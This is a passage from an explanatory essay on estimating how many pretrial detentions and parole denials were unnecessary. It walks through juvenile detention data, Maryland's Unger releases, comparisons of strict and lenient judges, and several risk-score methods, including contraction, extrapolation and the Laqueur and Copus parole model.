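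The gap might also come from imperfect matching. If the judges relied on something in the file that the matching missed, such as a second pending case, the files of the young people they ordered detained also showed higher risk. A risk score could have picked up that difference, and the judges' private impressions would explain less of the gap. The 15.6% rearrest rate applies to the controls, who were selected to resemble the detained group, and not to all the young people judges released.

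Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime. Police never solve many offences, so some of the 41 may have committed crimes without being caught, which would make unnecessary detentions look more common than they were. Police also arrest some innocent people, and may do so more readily when they already know a young person, which makes unnecessary detentions look rarer. If police paid extra attention to young people whom a judge had called dangerous, that could also explain part of the gap between the groups.

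The 90-day period is much longer than the young people would have been detained. When the Supreme Court upheld the New York law in Schall v. Martin (1984), it calculated that a young person accused of a serious crime could be held for at most 17 days before the hearing on the facts. If the 28 rearrests were spread evenly over the 90 days, only about five came within the first 17, and detaining all 69 young people until their hearings would have prevented only those five. The number could be higher if young people tend to reoffend soon after release, but it could also be lower, because some of the 28 would have been rearrested after detention anyway.

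A possible weakness is that the injunction may have changed whom judges detained, because a judge who knows that a detention order will last only a few hours has less reason to make it carefully. Some judges might have ordered detention more freely, as a warning or to protect themselves from blame, and others might have ordered it only in the worst cases. Either change would make the 69 differ from the young people whom judges detained in ordinary times.

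Fagan and Guggenheim concluded that preventive detention seemed unjustified. They weighed the few crimes averted against the harm to defendants, whose cases had worse outcomes and heavier sanctions. Someone who gave more weight to 13 arrests for violent felonies could accept all their figures and still disagree.

They also argued that predictions of danger had become impossible to disprove, because someone who commits no crime while detained might still have committed one if released. Steadman had made a similar point about psychiatrists.

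Mistaken releases were easy to find. Steadman quotes a newspaper editorial from Albany, New York, about four local cases, in two of which police had arrested men for killings after their release. The editorial cast doubt on the professional qualifications of the people who ran the state's mental health programmes and raised the question of how much crime across the state had the same cause. The injunction briefly made needless detention orders for young defendants visible too, until the ruling in Schall v. Martin let detention resume.

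### Life prisoners in Maryland

Until 1980, Maryland judges told juries that they could decide the law as well as the facts, and that anything the judge said about the law was only advice. In Unger v. State (2012), the state's highest court ruled that prisoners convicted under this instruction were entitled to new trials. Millemann, Bowman-Rivas and Smith (2019), in *Digging Them Out Alive*, count 237 such prisoners, almost all serving life with the possibility of parole. The three worked in a university programme that gave many of these prisoners legal help or social services. Millemann, Chapman and Feder report that 84% of the group's convictions were for murder and 13% for rape.

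By August 2018, 190 of the 237 had left prison and been free for more than three years on average. Three had gone back, two for technical breaches of probation and one for an assault that caused a minor injury. The Abell Foundation's *The Ungers, 5 Years and Counting* gives a slightly higher count of five returns among 188 people, and The Baltimore Banner later reported six among 200. The Justice Policy Institute's *Unger Fact Sheet* (2018) gives return rates of both "less than three percent" and one percent. All these figures cover only returns to prison, so they leave out any new arrest that did not lead to one.

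Prosecutors agreed to most of the releases, so they may have held on to the most dangerous prisoners, but this could not change the result much. Nine of the 237 prisoners died before their claims were settled, and 38 of the remaining 228 had not been freed by August 2018. Even if all 38 would have gone back to prison after release, 187 of the 228, or 82%, would not have gone back in the period observed.

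Merle Unger, whose appeal led to the ruling, was one of the 38. He had killed an off-duty police officer in 1975 and later escaped from a maximum-security prison. At his retrial a jury convicted him again, and he received another life sentence. A judge ordered his release when Unger was 73 and had gone more than three decades without a disciplinary infraction. A police chief who had opposed the release told the Banner that "if he commits another crime then Maryland will know they were wrong". While Unger was still in prison after the retrial, nothing he did could have shown in the same way that keeping him there was wrong.

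The Maryland releases are harder to interpret as evidence about parole decisions. The Justice Policy Institute reports that almost all of the group had been denied parole, either by the parole commission or by a governor who rejected its recommendation. Millemann and colleagues think the commission had probably not recommended most of them for parole, but it does not publish this information.

Many of the refusals were not based on a judgment about the individual. Maryland used to move life prisoners gradually towards release. In the last stage they worked outside during the day and spent weekends with their families. In 1993 one prisoner on this scheme killed a woman and himself. The state immediately sent every life prisoner on work release back to higher security, however well they were doing. In 1995 the governor, Parris Glendening, announced that "life means life" and rejected all of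 the commission's recommendations to parole life prisoners. A later governor continued the policy for two terms.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a ratchet toward caution. After a single visible failure, the state stopped releasing a whole class of people, and the good conduct of the others on the scheme did not change that. A court did so nearly twenty years later, on grounds unrelated to risk. Politics played a part as well as missing information, since the state already had records of prisoners doing well on work release. In 2018 Glendening said that the policy had been completely wrong.

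The low failure rate does not show that the refusals of the 1990s were unnecessary, because the freed prisoners were 64 years old on average, and many would have been around 40 when Glendening made his announcement. Their age also makes the usual comparison with Maryland's overall recidivism rate of 40% misleading. The Justice Policy Institute cites a fairer comparison, an analysis which found that about one in five people aged 55 and older who left Maryland prisons in 2013 returned. The Unger group still did much better.

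Exceptional support may be part of the reason. Lawyers, social workers and former prisoners helped the group with identity documents, benefits, housing and medical care, at a cost of about $6,000 a year per person, compared with $53,000 for imprisonment. About 70% went to live with relatives. Most were also on probation with suspended life sentences, so a serious violation could have returned them to prison for life. The results are therefore strong evidence that Maryland could release elderly life prisoners safely with this kind of help and supervision, but weaker evidence about what would have happened to the same people without it.

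Releases of people sentenced to life without parole as juveniles have had similar results. *Recidivism Outcomes for Early Release* (Nelson, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania study in which 15 of 287 people faced new charges within about five years of release, and a Washington study in which one of 71 was convicted of a new felony after at least three years. Age explains less here than it might in Maryland, because people sentenced as juveniles can leave prison much younger. But courts resentenced them individually and could keep in prison those who seemed most dangerous. The low rates show that many long sentences outlasted the danger, but they don't test parole boards' predictions, because no board could assess these people's risk under their original sentences.

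## Comparing strict and lenient bail judges

Mass releases by court order are rare, but busy bail courts produce similar evidence every day. In a large city, chance largely decides which judge hears a case, and some judges release many more people than others. Lenient judges therefore release people similar to those whom strict judges detain, and the conduct of those released suggests what the detainees would have done if released.

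Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, and a lottery decides which judge gets which case.

| | Released | Failed after release | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 105 (15%) | 300 |

Because of the lottery, both caseloads contain about the same number of people who would fail if released. That number is between 180 and 280, since 180 of the people the lenient judge released failed and up to 100 more might have failed among those detained. Of the people the strict judge released, 105 failed, so between 75 and 175 of the 300 people this judge detained would have failed. The other 125 to 225 detentions were unnecessary. Without the lenient judge's record, the number of unnecessary detentions could have been anywhere from 0 to 300.

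These bounds don't assume anything about how either judge thinks. Many studies add an assumption called monotonicity, which means that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release, plus some others. Here the lenient judge releases 200 others. Under monotonicity, those 200 people account for the 75 extra failures, so 37.5% of them would fail. By detaining them, the strict judge prevents 75 failures but also detains 125 people who would not have failed.

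However, judges may rank defendants differently. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, point out that the monotonicity assumption implies that all judges predict equally well and differ only in their release thresholds. They also note that the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist, who introduced the assumption, thought it unlikely to hold for officials who weigh several criteria.

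Suppose the lenient judge would have detained 50 of the people whom the strict judge would release. Then there are 250 people whom only the lenient judge would release, and their failure rate could be from 30% to 50%, depending on how the 50 would behave. The 37.5% figure is no longer reliable, but at least 125 of the strict judge's detentions are still unnecessary.

### How judges get their cases in New York City

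Most of the research uses data from New York City, where judges work rotating shifts, so the judge a defendant sees depends mainly on the time and place of the arrest. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied 595,186 cases and 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. They compared judges only within the same court and period, and found no sign that particular judges received riskier-looking defendants. Which judge a defendant saw also made no difference to whether the case ended at the first hearing, before any bail decision.

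The hearings usually last a few minutes and are held over a video link to the detention centre. Judges release about 70% of defendants on a promise to return and set money bail for most of the rest. They almost always refuse bail for charges such as murder and kidnapping, but these make up only about 0.8% of cases. A strict judge in these data is therefore mostly one who sets money bail more often or in larger amounts.

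Money bail complicates the comparison, which assumes that a judge affects failures only by deciding who gets out. A defendant whose family has paid bail has a financial reason to come to court. If strict judges demand money from people whom lenient judges would release on a promise to appear, some of the strict judges' better results may come from the money.

If bail money prevented 15 failures among the strict judge's 700 releases in the example, those 700 people would have had 120 failures on the lenient judge's terms. The number of unnecessary detentions would then be 140 to 240 instead of 125 to 225. Arnold and colleagues regard the assumption as standard and cite earlier studies that support it.

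### Contraction

Contraction, the method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, tests a risk score without estimating any missing outcome. It makes a lenient judge's decisions stricter, using the score to choose whom to detain:

1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge, and leave the people this judge detained in detention.
2. Rank the people this judge released by their risk scores.
3. Detain them on paper, starting with the highest score, until the release rate matches the strict judge's.
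4. Count the failures among those who remain. The records contain every one of these outcomes, because the lenient judge released the whole group.
5. Compare the result with the strict judge's actual failures.

In the example, the lenient judge released 900 people, with 180 failures. Suppose the 200 people with the highest scores account for 110 of those failures. Detaining them leaves 700 people released and 70 failures, compared with the strict judge's 105. The analyst can also detain just enough people to match the strict judge's 105 failures. If the 120 people with the highest scores account for 75 failures, detaining those 120 is enough.

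| | Released | Failed after release | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 105 | 300 |
| Contraction to the same release rate | 700 | 70 | 300 |
| Contraction to the same number of failures | 780 | 105 | 220 |

Using the score, a court could have cut failures by a third with the same number of detentions, or cut detentions by 27% with the same number of failures, but it could not have done both in full.

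Contraction compares two complete ways of deciding cases, each with recorded outcomes, and the lottery makes the caseloads comparable, so the judges don't have to rank defendants alike. It does need a lot of cases, since even with 1,000 per judge, a 95% confidence interval for the 35 prevented failures runs from about 10 to 60. Choosing the most lenient judge from the data can also mislead, since a judge may look lenient after a run of easy cases. Pooling several lenient judges reduces both problems, but the pool will have a lower release rate than its most lenient member.

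The 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay in detention at every step. Some may have scores low enough for release on the score alone, but nobody knows what they would have done if released. Contraction can therefore test only policies that are stricter than the most lenient judge, and it can't show how people whom no judge releases would behave. This limitation is minor in a court where some judges release nine defendants in ten, but serious for parole boards that refuse most applicants.

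The method also gives the score some credit that belongs to the lenient judge, who may have used unrecorded information to pick out 100 dangerous people. Suppose the score, used alone on all 1,000 cases, would detain only 60 of those 100. To keep the total at 300, it would detain 240 of the people the lenient judge released, instead of 200. If the additional 40 people include 14 failures, 56 known failures remain. The 40 people in the judge's group whom the score would release could add 0 to 40 more, for a total of 56 to 96. Even the worst case is better than the strict judge's 105. If the score's advantage had been smaller or the judge less lenient, the comparison could have been inconclusive.

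The original paper applied contraction to data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice. Later researchers extended the method to immigration detention, using the near-random assignment of people to prisons with different release rates.

### An algorithm against New York's judges

The best-known use of these ideas is the study by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on the outcomes of released defendants in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to detain. The algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. The study's headline figures refer to missed court dates as "crime" because they were the only risk that state law then told bail judges to consider.

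New York judges released about 73% of defendants in this period. At that rate, the second option would reduce detentions from 27 to about 16 of every 100 defendants. The other 11 would go home, and the total number of failures would stay the same because the algorithm would detain some high-risk people whom judges had released. Some of the 11 would still fail, so 11 is not a count of unnecessary detentions.

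A simulation that sorts all defendants again would also release people whom even the most lenient judges detained. Random assignment cannot show how these people would have behaved if released, so the estimate depends partly on how similar released people behaved. To check this weak point, Kleinberg and colleagues used the assignment of cases to compare the algorithm with stricter judges, as in contraction, and varied the assumed failure rate of detained defendants, as described earlier.

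Another objection is that judges may have aims the algorithm ignores. A judge who worries mainly about violence might reasonably detain someone who would come to court but could attack a witness. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would then seem better simply because its task was narrower. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

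Those results rule out the most obvious explanations for the algorithm's advantage, but judges can have other aims. They may release a risky defendant who is the only carer for a small child, or who would lose a job after a few days in jail. Such a release is likely to count as a failure on the judge's record even if the judge predicted the risk correctly. The 41.9% is best understood as an upper estimate of what a court could achieve if it cared only about the outcomes in the study and always followed the algorithm.

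### A judge who releases everyone

If a randomly assigned judge released every defendant, that judge's failure rate would be the failure rate for the whole population. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull call this a "supremely lenient" judge. None exists in New York, but some judges there release 85% of defendants or more. They therefore plot each judge's release rate against the failure rate among the defendants that judge released, fit a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

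Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) estimates that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if everyone were released. Combined with the release and failure rates in their 2024 draft of *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, these estimates imply a failure rate for the defendants judges detained.

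| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76% | 69% |
| Failure rate of the released | 27% | 34% |
| Estimated failure rate if all were released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Implied failure rate of the detained | about 59% | about 65% |

The last row comes from the weighted average used earlier for the parole board. For white defendants, those released contribute 0.76 × 27%, or 20.5 percentage points, to the 34.6%. The remaining 14.1 points must come from the 24% who were detained, which implies a failure rate of about 59% for them.

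By this estimate, detained defendants would have failed at about twice the rate of released ones, a little below the 2.6 times that Fagan and Guggenheim's data implied for family court judges. New York's bail judges could evidently tell riskier defendants from safer ones to some extent. But about 41% of detained white defendants and 35% of detained Black defendants would have come to court and avoided a new arrest.

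Those percentages depend heavily on the line. Only about a quarter of white defendants were detained, so a one-point error in the 34.6% figure changes the implied failure rate of those detained by about four points. For Black defendants, the same error changes it by about three.

The estimated share of unnecessary detentions depends on the shape of the line fitted to the judges' failure rates. Suppose three judges release 60%, 70% and 80% of their defendants, and 20%, 23% and 26.5% of the people they release fail. A straight line through these points reaches a failure rate of 32.9% at a release rate of 100%. A gentle curve, which fits the points slightly better, reaches 35%. For the judge who releases 80%, the straight line implies that 59% of the detained defendants would fail if released, and the curve implies 69%. The share of that judge's detentions that were unnecessary is therefore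 41% under the straight line and 31% under the curve.

More data from these judges cannot show which shape is right, because none of them released the last 20% of defendants. Without choosing a shape, an analyst can say only that the overall failure rate is between 21.2% and 41.2%. The few defendants whom even a very lenient judge detains may also be much more dangerous than the last ones that judge releases, in which case any smooth line would understate the risk.

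Arnold and colleagues use a flexible method in which the final stretch of the line depends mainly on the most lenient judges. Their findings on race changed little when they tried other shapes for the line. This makes the findings more credible, but all the shapes could be wrong in the same direction at release rates that no judge reaches. The method has the advantage of not assuming monotonicity, so judges can rank defendants differently as long as the average relationship between release rates and failure rates continues along the line.

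The method's original purpose was to measure discrimination. Judges in New York released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than the rate for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues estimated that 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Stricter judges tended to have larger gaps.

### Building a score for people nobody released

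The same extrapolation can improve a risk score that would otherwise reflect only released people. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) applies it to scores that add up weighted facts about a defendant.

Researchers can fit such a score using averages for the whole population, without knowing every defendant's outcome. These averages include the overall failure rate and the share of defendants who both have a given characteristic, such as an earlier felony conviction, and would fail if released. Arnold and colleagues calculate each average separately for the people each judge released, extrapolate it to a release rate of 100%, and use the results to choose the score's weights.

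The 2024 draft applies this method to a score based on 12 recorded facts. Correcting for missing outcomes reduced the average squared error of the predictions by about 12.5%. Because the researchers had no outcomes for detained people, they calculated the new score's error from the same extrapolated averages. If the line used to extrapolate has the wrong shape, both the score and the estimate of its accuracy will be wrong.

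The uncorrected score gave an average risk of 31% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants. The extrapolated averages are 34.6% and 43.6%, so the score underestimated risk for both groups, especially Black defendants. We would expect this if judges act on real warning signs missing from the file, and an analyst relying on the score would overcount unnecessary detentions.

The score also averaged 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Correcting for missing outcomes barely changed this gap. To remove it, Arnold and colleagues adjusted each recorded fact before fitting the score. For example, they estimated how much more often Black defendants had an earlier felony conviction than white defendants whose conduct if released would be the same, and subtracted the difference. The resulting score had no gap,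 and its error was still 12.1% lower than the original's. Its legal status is unclear because the adjustment explicitly uses a defendant's race.

Missing outcomes distort some measurements more than others. In the 2021 paper, the three economists tested a more complex algorithm that recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same conduct. Using only released defendants would have understated the gap by 1.2 points. They concluded that selection caused little bias in that comparison, although it greatly affected the estimated level of risk.

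### Several judges as an instrument

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This method does not rely on linear extrapolation, but it requires that judges differ in how readily they release similar people, that people with the same recorded facts are assigned to judges at random, and that the judge affects the recorded outcome only through release.

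Even when all of this is true, the data do not determine how many people would fail. An exact answer needs a further assumption: hidden facts that change how much the choice of judge matters must be unrelated to hidden facts that affect risk. With two judges, the failure rate for people with the same recorded facts would then be

(lenient judge's failures per case − strict judge's failures per case) / (lenient release rate − strict release rate)

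If we treat all defendants of the two judges at the start of this section as having the same recorded facts, the formula gives a failure rate of (0.18 − 0.105) / (0.90 − 0.70), or 37.5%. This is impossible, because the lenient judge's record shows that the rate would be only 28% even if all 100 people that judge detained would have failed. The formula is valid only if the 200 people on whom the judges disagree are typical of everyone, but they are riskier than average because both judges release the safest people first.

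The assumption would hold if the files contained everything relevant to risk. It would also hold if the hidden facts that influence judges had nothing to do with conduct, or if a good impression at the hearing raised the chance of release by the same amount before every judge. Chen and colleagues concede that these conditions may often fail.

Their alternative uses only bounds on the failure rate, calculated from each judge's record. The strict judge's record allows a rate from 10.5% to 40.5%, and the lenient judge's allows 18% to 28%. The true rate must lie within both ranges, so they keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. With many judges, these two limits may come from different judges.

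They then train a model to make as few errors as possible in the worst case the bounds allow. If the whole range of possible failure rates for a kind of person is below 50%, the model predicts success. If the range includes 50%, the model predicts success when the midpoint is below 50% and failure when it is above. Like the methods of Liu and colleagues, this treats an unnecessary detention and a failed release as equally bad, so a court with a release threshold of 15% would have to weight the two errors differently.

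Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, assigned the loans to them at random and hid the outcomes of any the officers refused. The officers responded to a hidden variable constructed to be related to repayment.

The model based on bounds was generally more accurate than models trained only on accepted applicants, and its advantage grew as the hidden variable became more influential. Reweighting by recorded facts helped little. The model based on bounds did better than the exact formula even where the extra assumption was true. The formula divides one estimate by another, so small errors can have large effects when decision-makers' acceptance rates are similar.

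The experiment shows that the method can correct for hidden information when assignment really is random. It is weaker evidence of how much real judges' hidden reasons distort a risk score, because the researchers chose how strong those reasons were in the experiment.

### Poor predictions and different aims

Comparing failure rates is not enough to distinguish a judge who predicts badly from one who predicts well but applies a different standard. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, note that people generally find it hard to reason about probabilities, so even experienced judges face a difficult task. In another 2024 paper, Rambachan looks for decisions that no single release threshold could explain.

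Suppose a strict judge releases many defendants of kind A, and 45% of them fail. Out of 100 defendants of kind B, the same judge releases 40, of whom 4 fail, and detains 60. A lenient judge who receives 100 similar defendants of kind B releases 90, of whom 14 fail. Even if the 10 people the lenient judge detained would all have failed, at most 24 of the 100 would fail if released. The strict judge's group is similar and 4 of its failures are already known, so at most 20 of the 60 people the strict judge detained would have failed. That is a failure rate of at most 33%, compared with 45% for the kind A defendants the judge released.

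The strict judge releases people whose average risk is 45% and detains others whose average risk is at most 33%. A judge who predicted risk accurately and applied one threshold to everyone could not do this, whatever the threshold. Private information does not justify the pattern either, because the calculation uses people's actual behavior and assumes the worst about those whose behavior is unknown.

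This might still not be a mistake if the judge has other aims. For example, if the A defendants are mostly parents of young children, the judge may knowingly accept more risk for them. A researcher must therefore decide which characteristics could properly change the threshold, and compare only defendants who are alike in those respects. A researcher who thinks judges may consider almost any characteristic will be able to prove few mistakes.

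Using this kind of test, Rambachan estimated that "at least 20% of judges" in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct given defendants' characteristics, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The figure is a minimum because it excludes judges whose mistakes could be explained by favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. Because it is a share of judges rather than decisions, it cannot be converted into a number of unnecessary detentions.

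The same reasoning applies to judges who see a risk score and override it. A judge who follows the score's ranking but applies a stricter threshold than recommended will have the same failure rate as the score would at that judge's release rate. A judge whose overrides draw on useful private information will have a lower failure rate. If the rate is higher, the overrides are making the decisions less accurate.

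If the strict judge in the first example had been overriding a score, the overrides would have added at least 9 failures without increasing the number of people released. The judge released 700 people, of whom 105 failed. The score alone would also have released 700, with between 56 and 96 failures.

Separating the overrides by direction is harder, because the evidence on cautious overrides has to come from colleagues. Suppose half of each judge's 1,000 defendants have scores that favour release:

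| Score favoured release | Released | Failed after release | Detained (cautious overrides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge (500) | 490 | 39 | 10 |
| Strict judge (500) | 420 | 27 | 80 |

If all 500 of these people went free, 39 to 49 would fail. The strict judge's 80 cautious overrides therefore include 12 to 22 people who would have failed. That is 15% to 28% of them, compared with 6% of the low-scoring people the judge released. The judge saw something in these defendants that the score did not reflect, but 58 to 68 of the 80 detentions were still unnecessary.

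## Estimating unnecessary denials by parole boards

Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers works much less well for parole than for bail, because New York's parole board released only about 20% of applicants from 2012 to 2015. Laqueur and Copus point out that even if the most lenient member had released 40%, the comparison would provide no information about the other 60%. If police later arrested 30% of the people that member released, the arrest rate if all applicants were released could be anywhere from 12% to 72%.

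Individual commissioners' leniency is also hard to measure in New York, because two or three of them usually decide a case together. Laqueur and Copus could not use contraction because their records did not name the commissioners.

Parole does have one advantage over bail for researchers, because most people whom a board refuses leave prison eventually.

### A model trained on parolees

Laqueur and Copus matched hearing results from the board's online calendar to state arrest records. They studied Black, Hispanic and white men. Of the 19,713 people who had hearings from 2012 to 2015, they trained their model on the 4,168 whom the board released. The model used 91 recorded facts, mostly about age, sentence, prison and criminal history, to predict whether a person would be arrested again within three years, and whether they would be arrested for a violent felony in that time.

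The model's data do not include COMPAS scores, disciplinary records, prison programmes, letters of support or plans for life after release, all of which commissioners consider.

The model combines the predictions of several standard methods and gives more weight to those that do better on people left out of the training data. Given one parolee who had a new arrest and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the arrested parolee 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For violent felony arrests, the figure was 72%.

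The people the board released and the people it denied had similar predicted risks. If the predictions are accurate, the board was denying many low-risk prisoners and releasing many high-risk ones. But the model was trained only on parolees, so it may underestimate the risk of the people the board denied. Laqueur and Copus checked for this error in three ways.

### Second hearings

The first test concerns the board's decisions rather than crime. Laqueur and Copus trained a second model to predict release, and applied it to 3,642 people who were denied parole and had another hearing before the end of 2015. Their predicted chance of release at the first hearing averaged 20%, and 24% were granted release at the second. If the board had denied them because of some lasting problem that the data did not record, the same problem should have counted against them again, and the second figure should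 have been below 20%. People with a higher predicted chance at the first hearing were also more likely to be granted release at the second.

This test can miss large hidden differences between prisoners when a board releases few people. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, but 50 have a 40% chance of release and the other 50 have none. The board releases 20 and denies 80. At the next hearing, 30 of those 80 have a 40% chance and 50 still have none, so the board will release 12, or 15%. Even this extreme hidden difference lowers the release rate by only five percentage points. Two more years of good conduct could easily offset that drop, as could commissioners' feeling that the prisoner had now served long enough.

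Laqueur and Copus acknowledge that prisoners may change between hearings. They also note that the test can show only whether hidden facts affect release, not whether those facts predict crime.

### Releases after the sentence expired

The second test compares the model's predictions with three years of arrest records for the 6,784 people released when their sentences expired. The test is demanding because the board never agreed to release any of these people.

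The model's predictions for any arrest were accurate. For violent felonies, it predicted an arrest rate of 9%, but the actual rate was 11.7%. Among parolees the rate was 6.9%, so the recorded facts explain a little under half of the gap between the two groups. The rest could come from commissioners' private information or from differences after release, such as how closely parole officers supervised each group.

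The people in this test left prison an average of about nine months after their last hearing, and their risk may have fallen by then. Laqueur and Copus think a large fall is unlikely. If the true risk of a violent arrest had been twice the prediction at the hearing, it would have had to fall from 18% to 11.7% in nine months, in a group with an average age of 38. They also found that people who waited longer for release were no less likely to be arrested again.

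That last comparison is weak evidence, because people who wait longer may already have been riskier. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) avoids this problem by using Georgia's parole guidelines. The guidelines gave prisoners points for characteristics that predict success, and recommended much less prison time for people with nine points than for people with eight. The typical prisoner with eight points served over three months longer, although the two groups were otherwise similar. Kuziemko used such jumps in the guidelines to estimate that each extra month in prison lowered the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points. An ordinary comparison that adjusted for recorded facts found an effect of only 0.5 percentage points.

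If time in prison had the same effect in New York as in Georgia, nine months would lower the failure rate by about 12 points. A group with a 40% arrest rate after expiry would then have had a 52% rate if released at the hearing, which is 30% higher. The effect is probably smaller in New York, because the Georgia prisoners were younger and had served only about two years. Still, the model's accuracy in predicting any arrest among people released at expiry does not prove that it would have been accurate if they had been released at the hearing.

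The test also leaves out most of the people the board denied. From 2012 to 2015, the board denied parole at least once to 16,068 people, and the 6,784 people released when their sentences expired are 42% of that number. Some of the others later got parole, and some were still in prison when the follow-up began.

Life prisoners can never be in this group, but they strongly affect the results. More than a quarter of the parolees had no maximum sentence, and only 13% of these were arrested again within three years, compared with 31% of all parolees. The model is therefore likely to give low risk scores to many of the life prisoners who were denied parole, and a policy based on its predictions would release them early on. The Unger releases in Maryland suggest that elderly life prisoners can do well after release, but that group had unusual support.

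### The extra releases of 2017

The third test uses a rise in the board's release rate, which reached 31% in 2017 after new members were appointed. The recorded characteristics of the applicants had hardly changed since 2016, so the board was probably releasing people it would previously have denied. Laqueur and Copus compared the model's predictions with one year of arrest records for 1,998 people released in 2017. The model predicted that 15% would have a new arrest, and 17.6% did.

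That gap of 2.6 percentage points looks small, but the model may have been right about the people whom the board would have released anyway. The whole error would then come from the additional parolees:

1. At the old release rate, the board would have released 20 of every 100 applicants. It released 31, so 11 of every 31 parolees, or about 35%, were additional.
2. If this 35% accounts for the whole gap, their arrest rate was 2.6 / 0.35, or about 7.4 points, higher than predicted.
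3. If the model predicted 15% for them too, their actual rate was about 22.4%, which is roughly 50% higher than predicted.

The 50% excess risk is a rough estimate. With 1,998 people, the observed rate could vary by chance from about 16% to 19%, which puts the additional parolees' excess risk between roughly 20% and 80%. The calculation also assumes that the new board released everyone the old one would have released. If the new board also had different preferences, more than 35% of the parolees were people the old board would have denied, and their risk was closer to the model's prediction.

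For violent felonies, the predicted and observed rates were both 3%. Laqueur and Copus take this as a sign that selective labels caused no problem for that outcome, but 3% of the group is only about 60 people. The additional parolees could have been up to 70% riskier than predicted without producing a difference distinguishable from chance.

The model's errors also differed between the two groups. It underestimated violent arrests but not overall arrests for the expiry releases, and overall arrests but not violent arrests for the 2017 releases. These findings are compatible because the groups and follow-up periods differ, but they make it hard to choose a single correction. Laqueur and Copus instead report results under a range of assumptions, from the predictions being accurate to everyone the board denied having twice the predicted risk.

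### How many denials were unnecessary

Laqueur and Copus predict that 35% would have had a new arrest within three years if the board had released everyone from 2012 to 2015. The rate for the people it paroled, about a fifth of the total, was 31%. The predicted rate for the people it denied is therefore (35% − 0.2 × 31%) / 0.8, or 36%. The same calculation for violent felonies, with rates of 8% overall and 6.9% for parolees, gives about 8%.

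| True risk of the people denied parole | No new arrest within three years | No violent felony arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 64% | 92% |
| 50% higher | 46% | 88% |
| Twice as high | 28% | 83% |

The share of unnecessary denials depends more on which outcomes count as failures than on how far the model underestimates risk. If the purpose of denying parole is to prevent violent felonies, more than four in five denials were unnecessary, even if the true risk was twice what the model predicted. If any arrest counts as a failure, the share could be well under half.

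Three years is also longer than a denial lasts, since the board must hold another hearing within two years. Some people who would have been arrested in the third year would have been free by then even after a denial. The arrest records cover only New York and leave out sealed arrests.

Laqueur and Copus describe a doubling of risk as a conservative assumption, but it is not far from what has been found in New York's courts. It implies that people denied parole would fail at about 2.3 times the rate of parolees. The multiple was about 2.6 for young people detained by the family courts and was estimated at about 2 for the city's bail judges. The expiry releases are the best reason to think the parole board's figure is lower.

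Doubling everyone's risk also assumes that the hidden risk is proportional to the predicted risk. A prisoner with a predicted risk of 5% is raised only to 10%. If commissioners had correctly seen a risk of 40% in some of these prisoners, doubling would understate their risk, and a risk-based policy would release these prisoners first. The expiry releases offer some reassurance, because the model's error on violent arrests was larger for people with high predicted risk than for those with low predicted risk.

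### Releasing by predicted risk

Laqueur and Copus ranked all the applicants by predicted risk and simulated releasing the safest first. They used actual arrest records for people the board had released and predictions for the others. If the predictions were right, the board could have released 80% of applicants in 2015, instead of the 20% it did release, without raising the arrest rate among those released, either for any crime or for violent felonies. If the people the board denied were twice as risky as predicted, it could have released 49%.

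They also calculated how low the arrest rates could have been with the same number of releases. For 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| Policy | Released | New arrest within three years | Violent felony arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's decisions in 2015 | 200 | 66 (33%) | 12 (6%) |
| Release the safest 200, predictions right | 200 | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| Release the safest 200, risk doubled | 200 | 34 (17%) | 6 (3%) |
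| Release more at the same arrest rates, predictions right | 800 | up to 264 | up to 48 |
| Release more at the same arrest rates, risk doubled | 490 | up to 162 | up to 29 |

Releasing more people can increase the number of arrests even if the arrest rate stays the same. Compared with releasing 200 people, releasing 490 could lead to almost 100 more people with a new arrest over three years, and releasing 800 could lead to almost 200 more. Many of these additional people would have left prison within a few years anyway, so part of the increase is crime that would otherwise have happened later. Someone who cares about the number of victims in the near future would still want to see both the arrest rate and the number of arrests.

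The second and third rows of the table are the stronger criticism of the board because they involve no extra releases. A board that was merely too cautious would still release the safest 20% of applicants, but New York's board released people whose arrest rate was about twice what it could have been, even under the doubled-risk assumption. Under that assumption, 62% of the people it paroled could have been replaced by prisoners with a lower risk of violence. A higher release threshold would not by itself correct this, because the board was not ranking people mainly by risk.

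By 2018 the board was releasing about 43% of applicants. Laqueur and Copus estimate that it could have released almost 50% more at the same arrest rates, even assuming doubled risk. They also found that it could have released Black, Hispanic and white applicants at equal rates while keeping almost all of these gains.

### Denials that do not rest on a prediction

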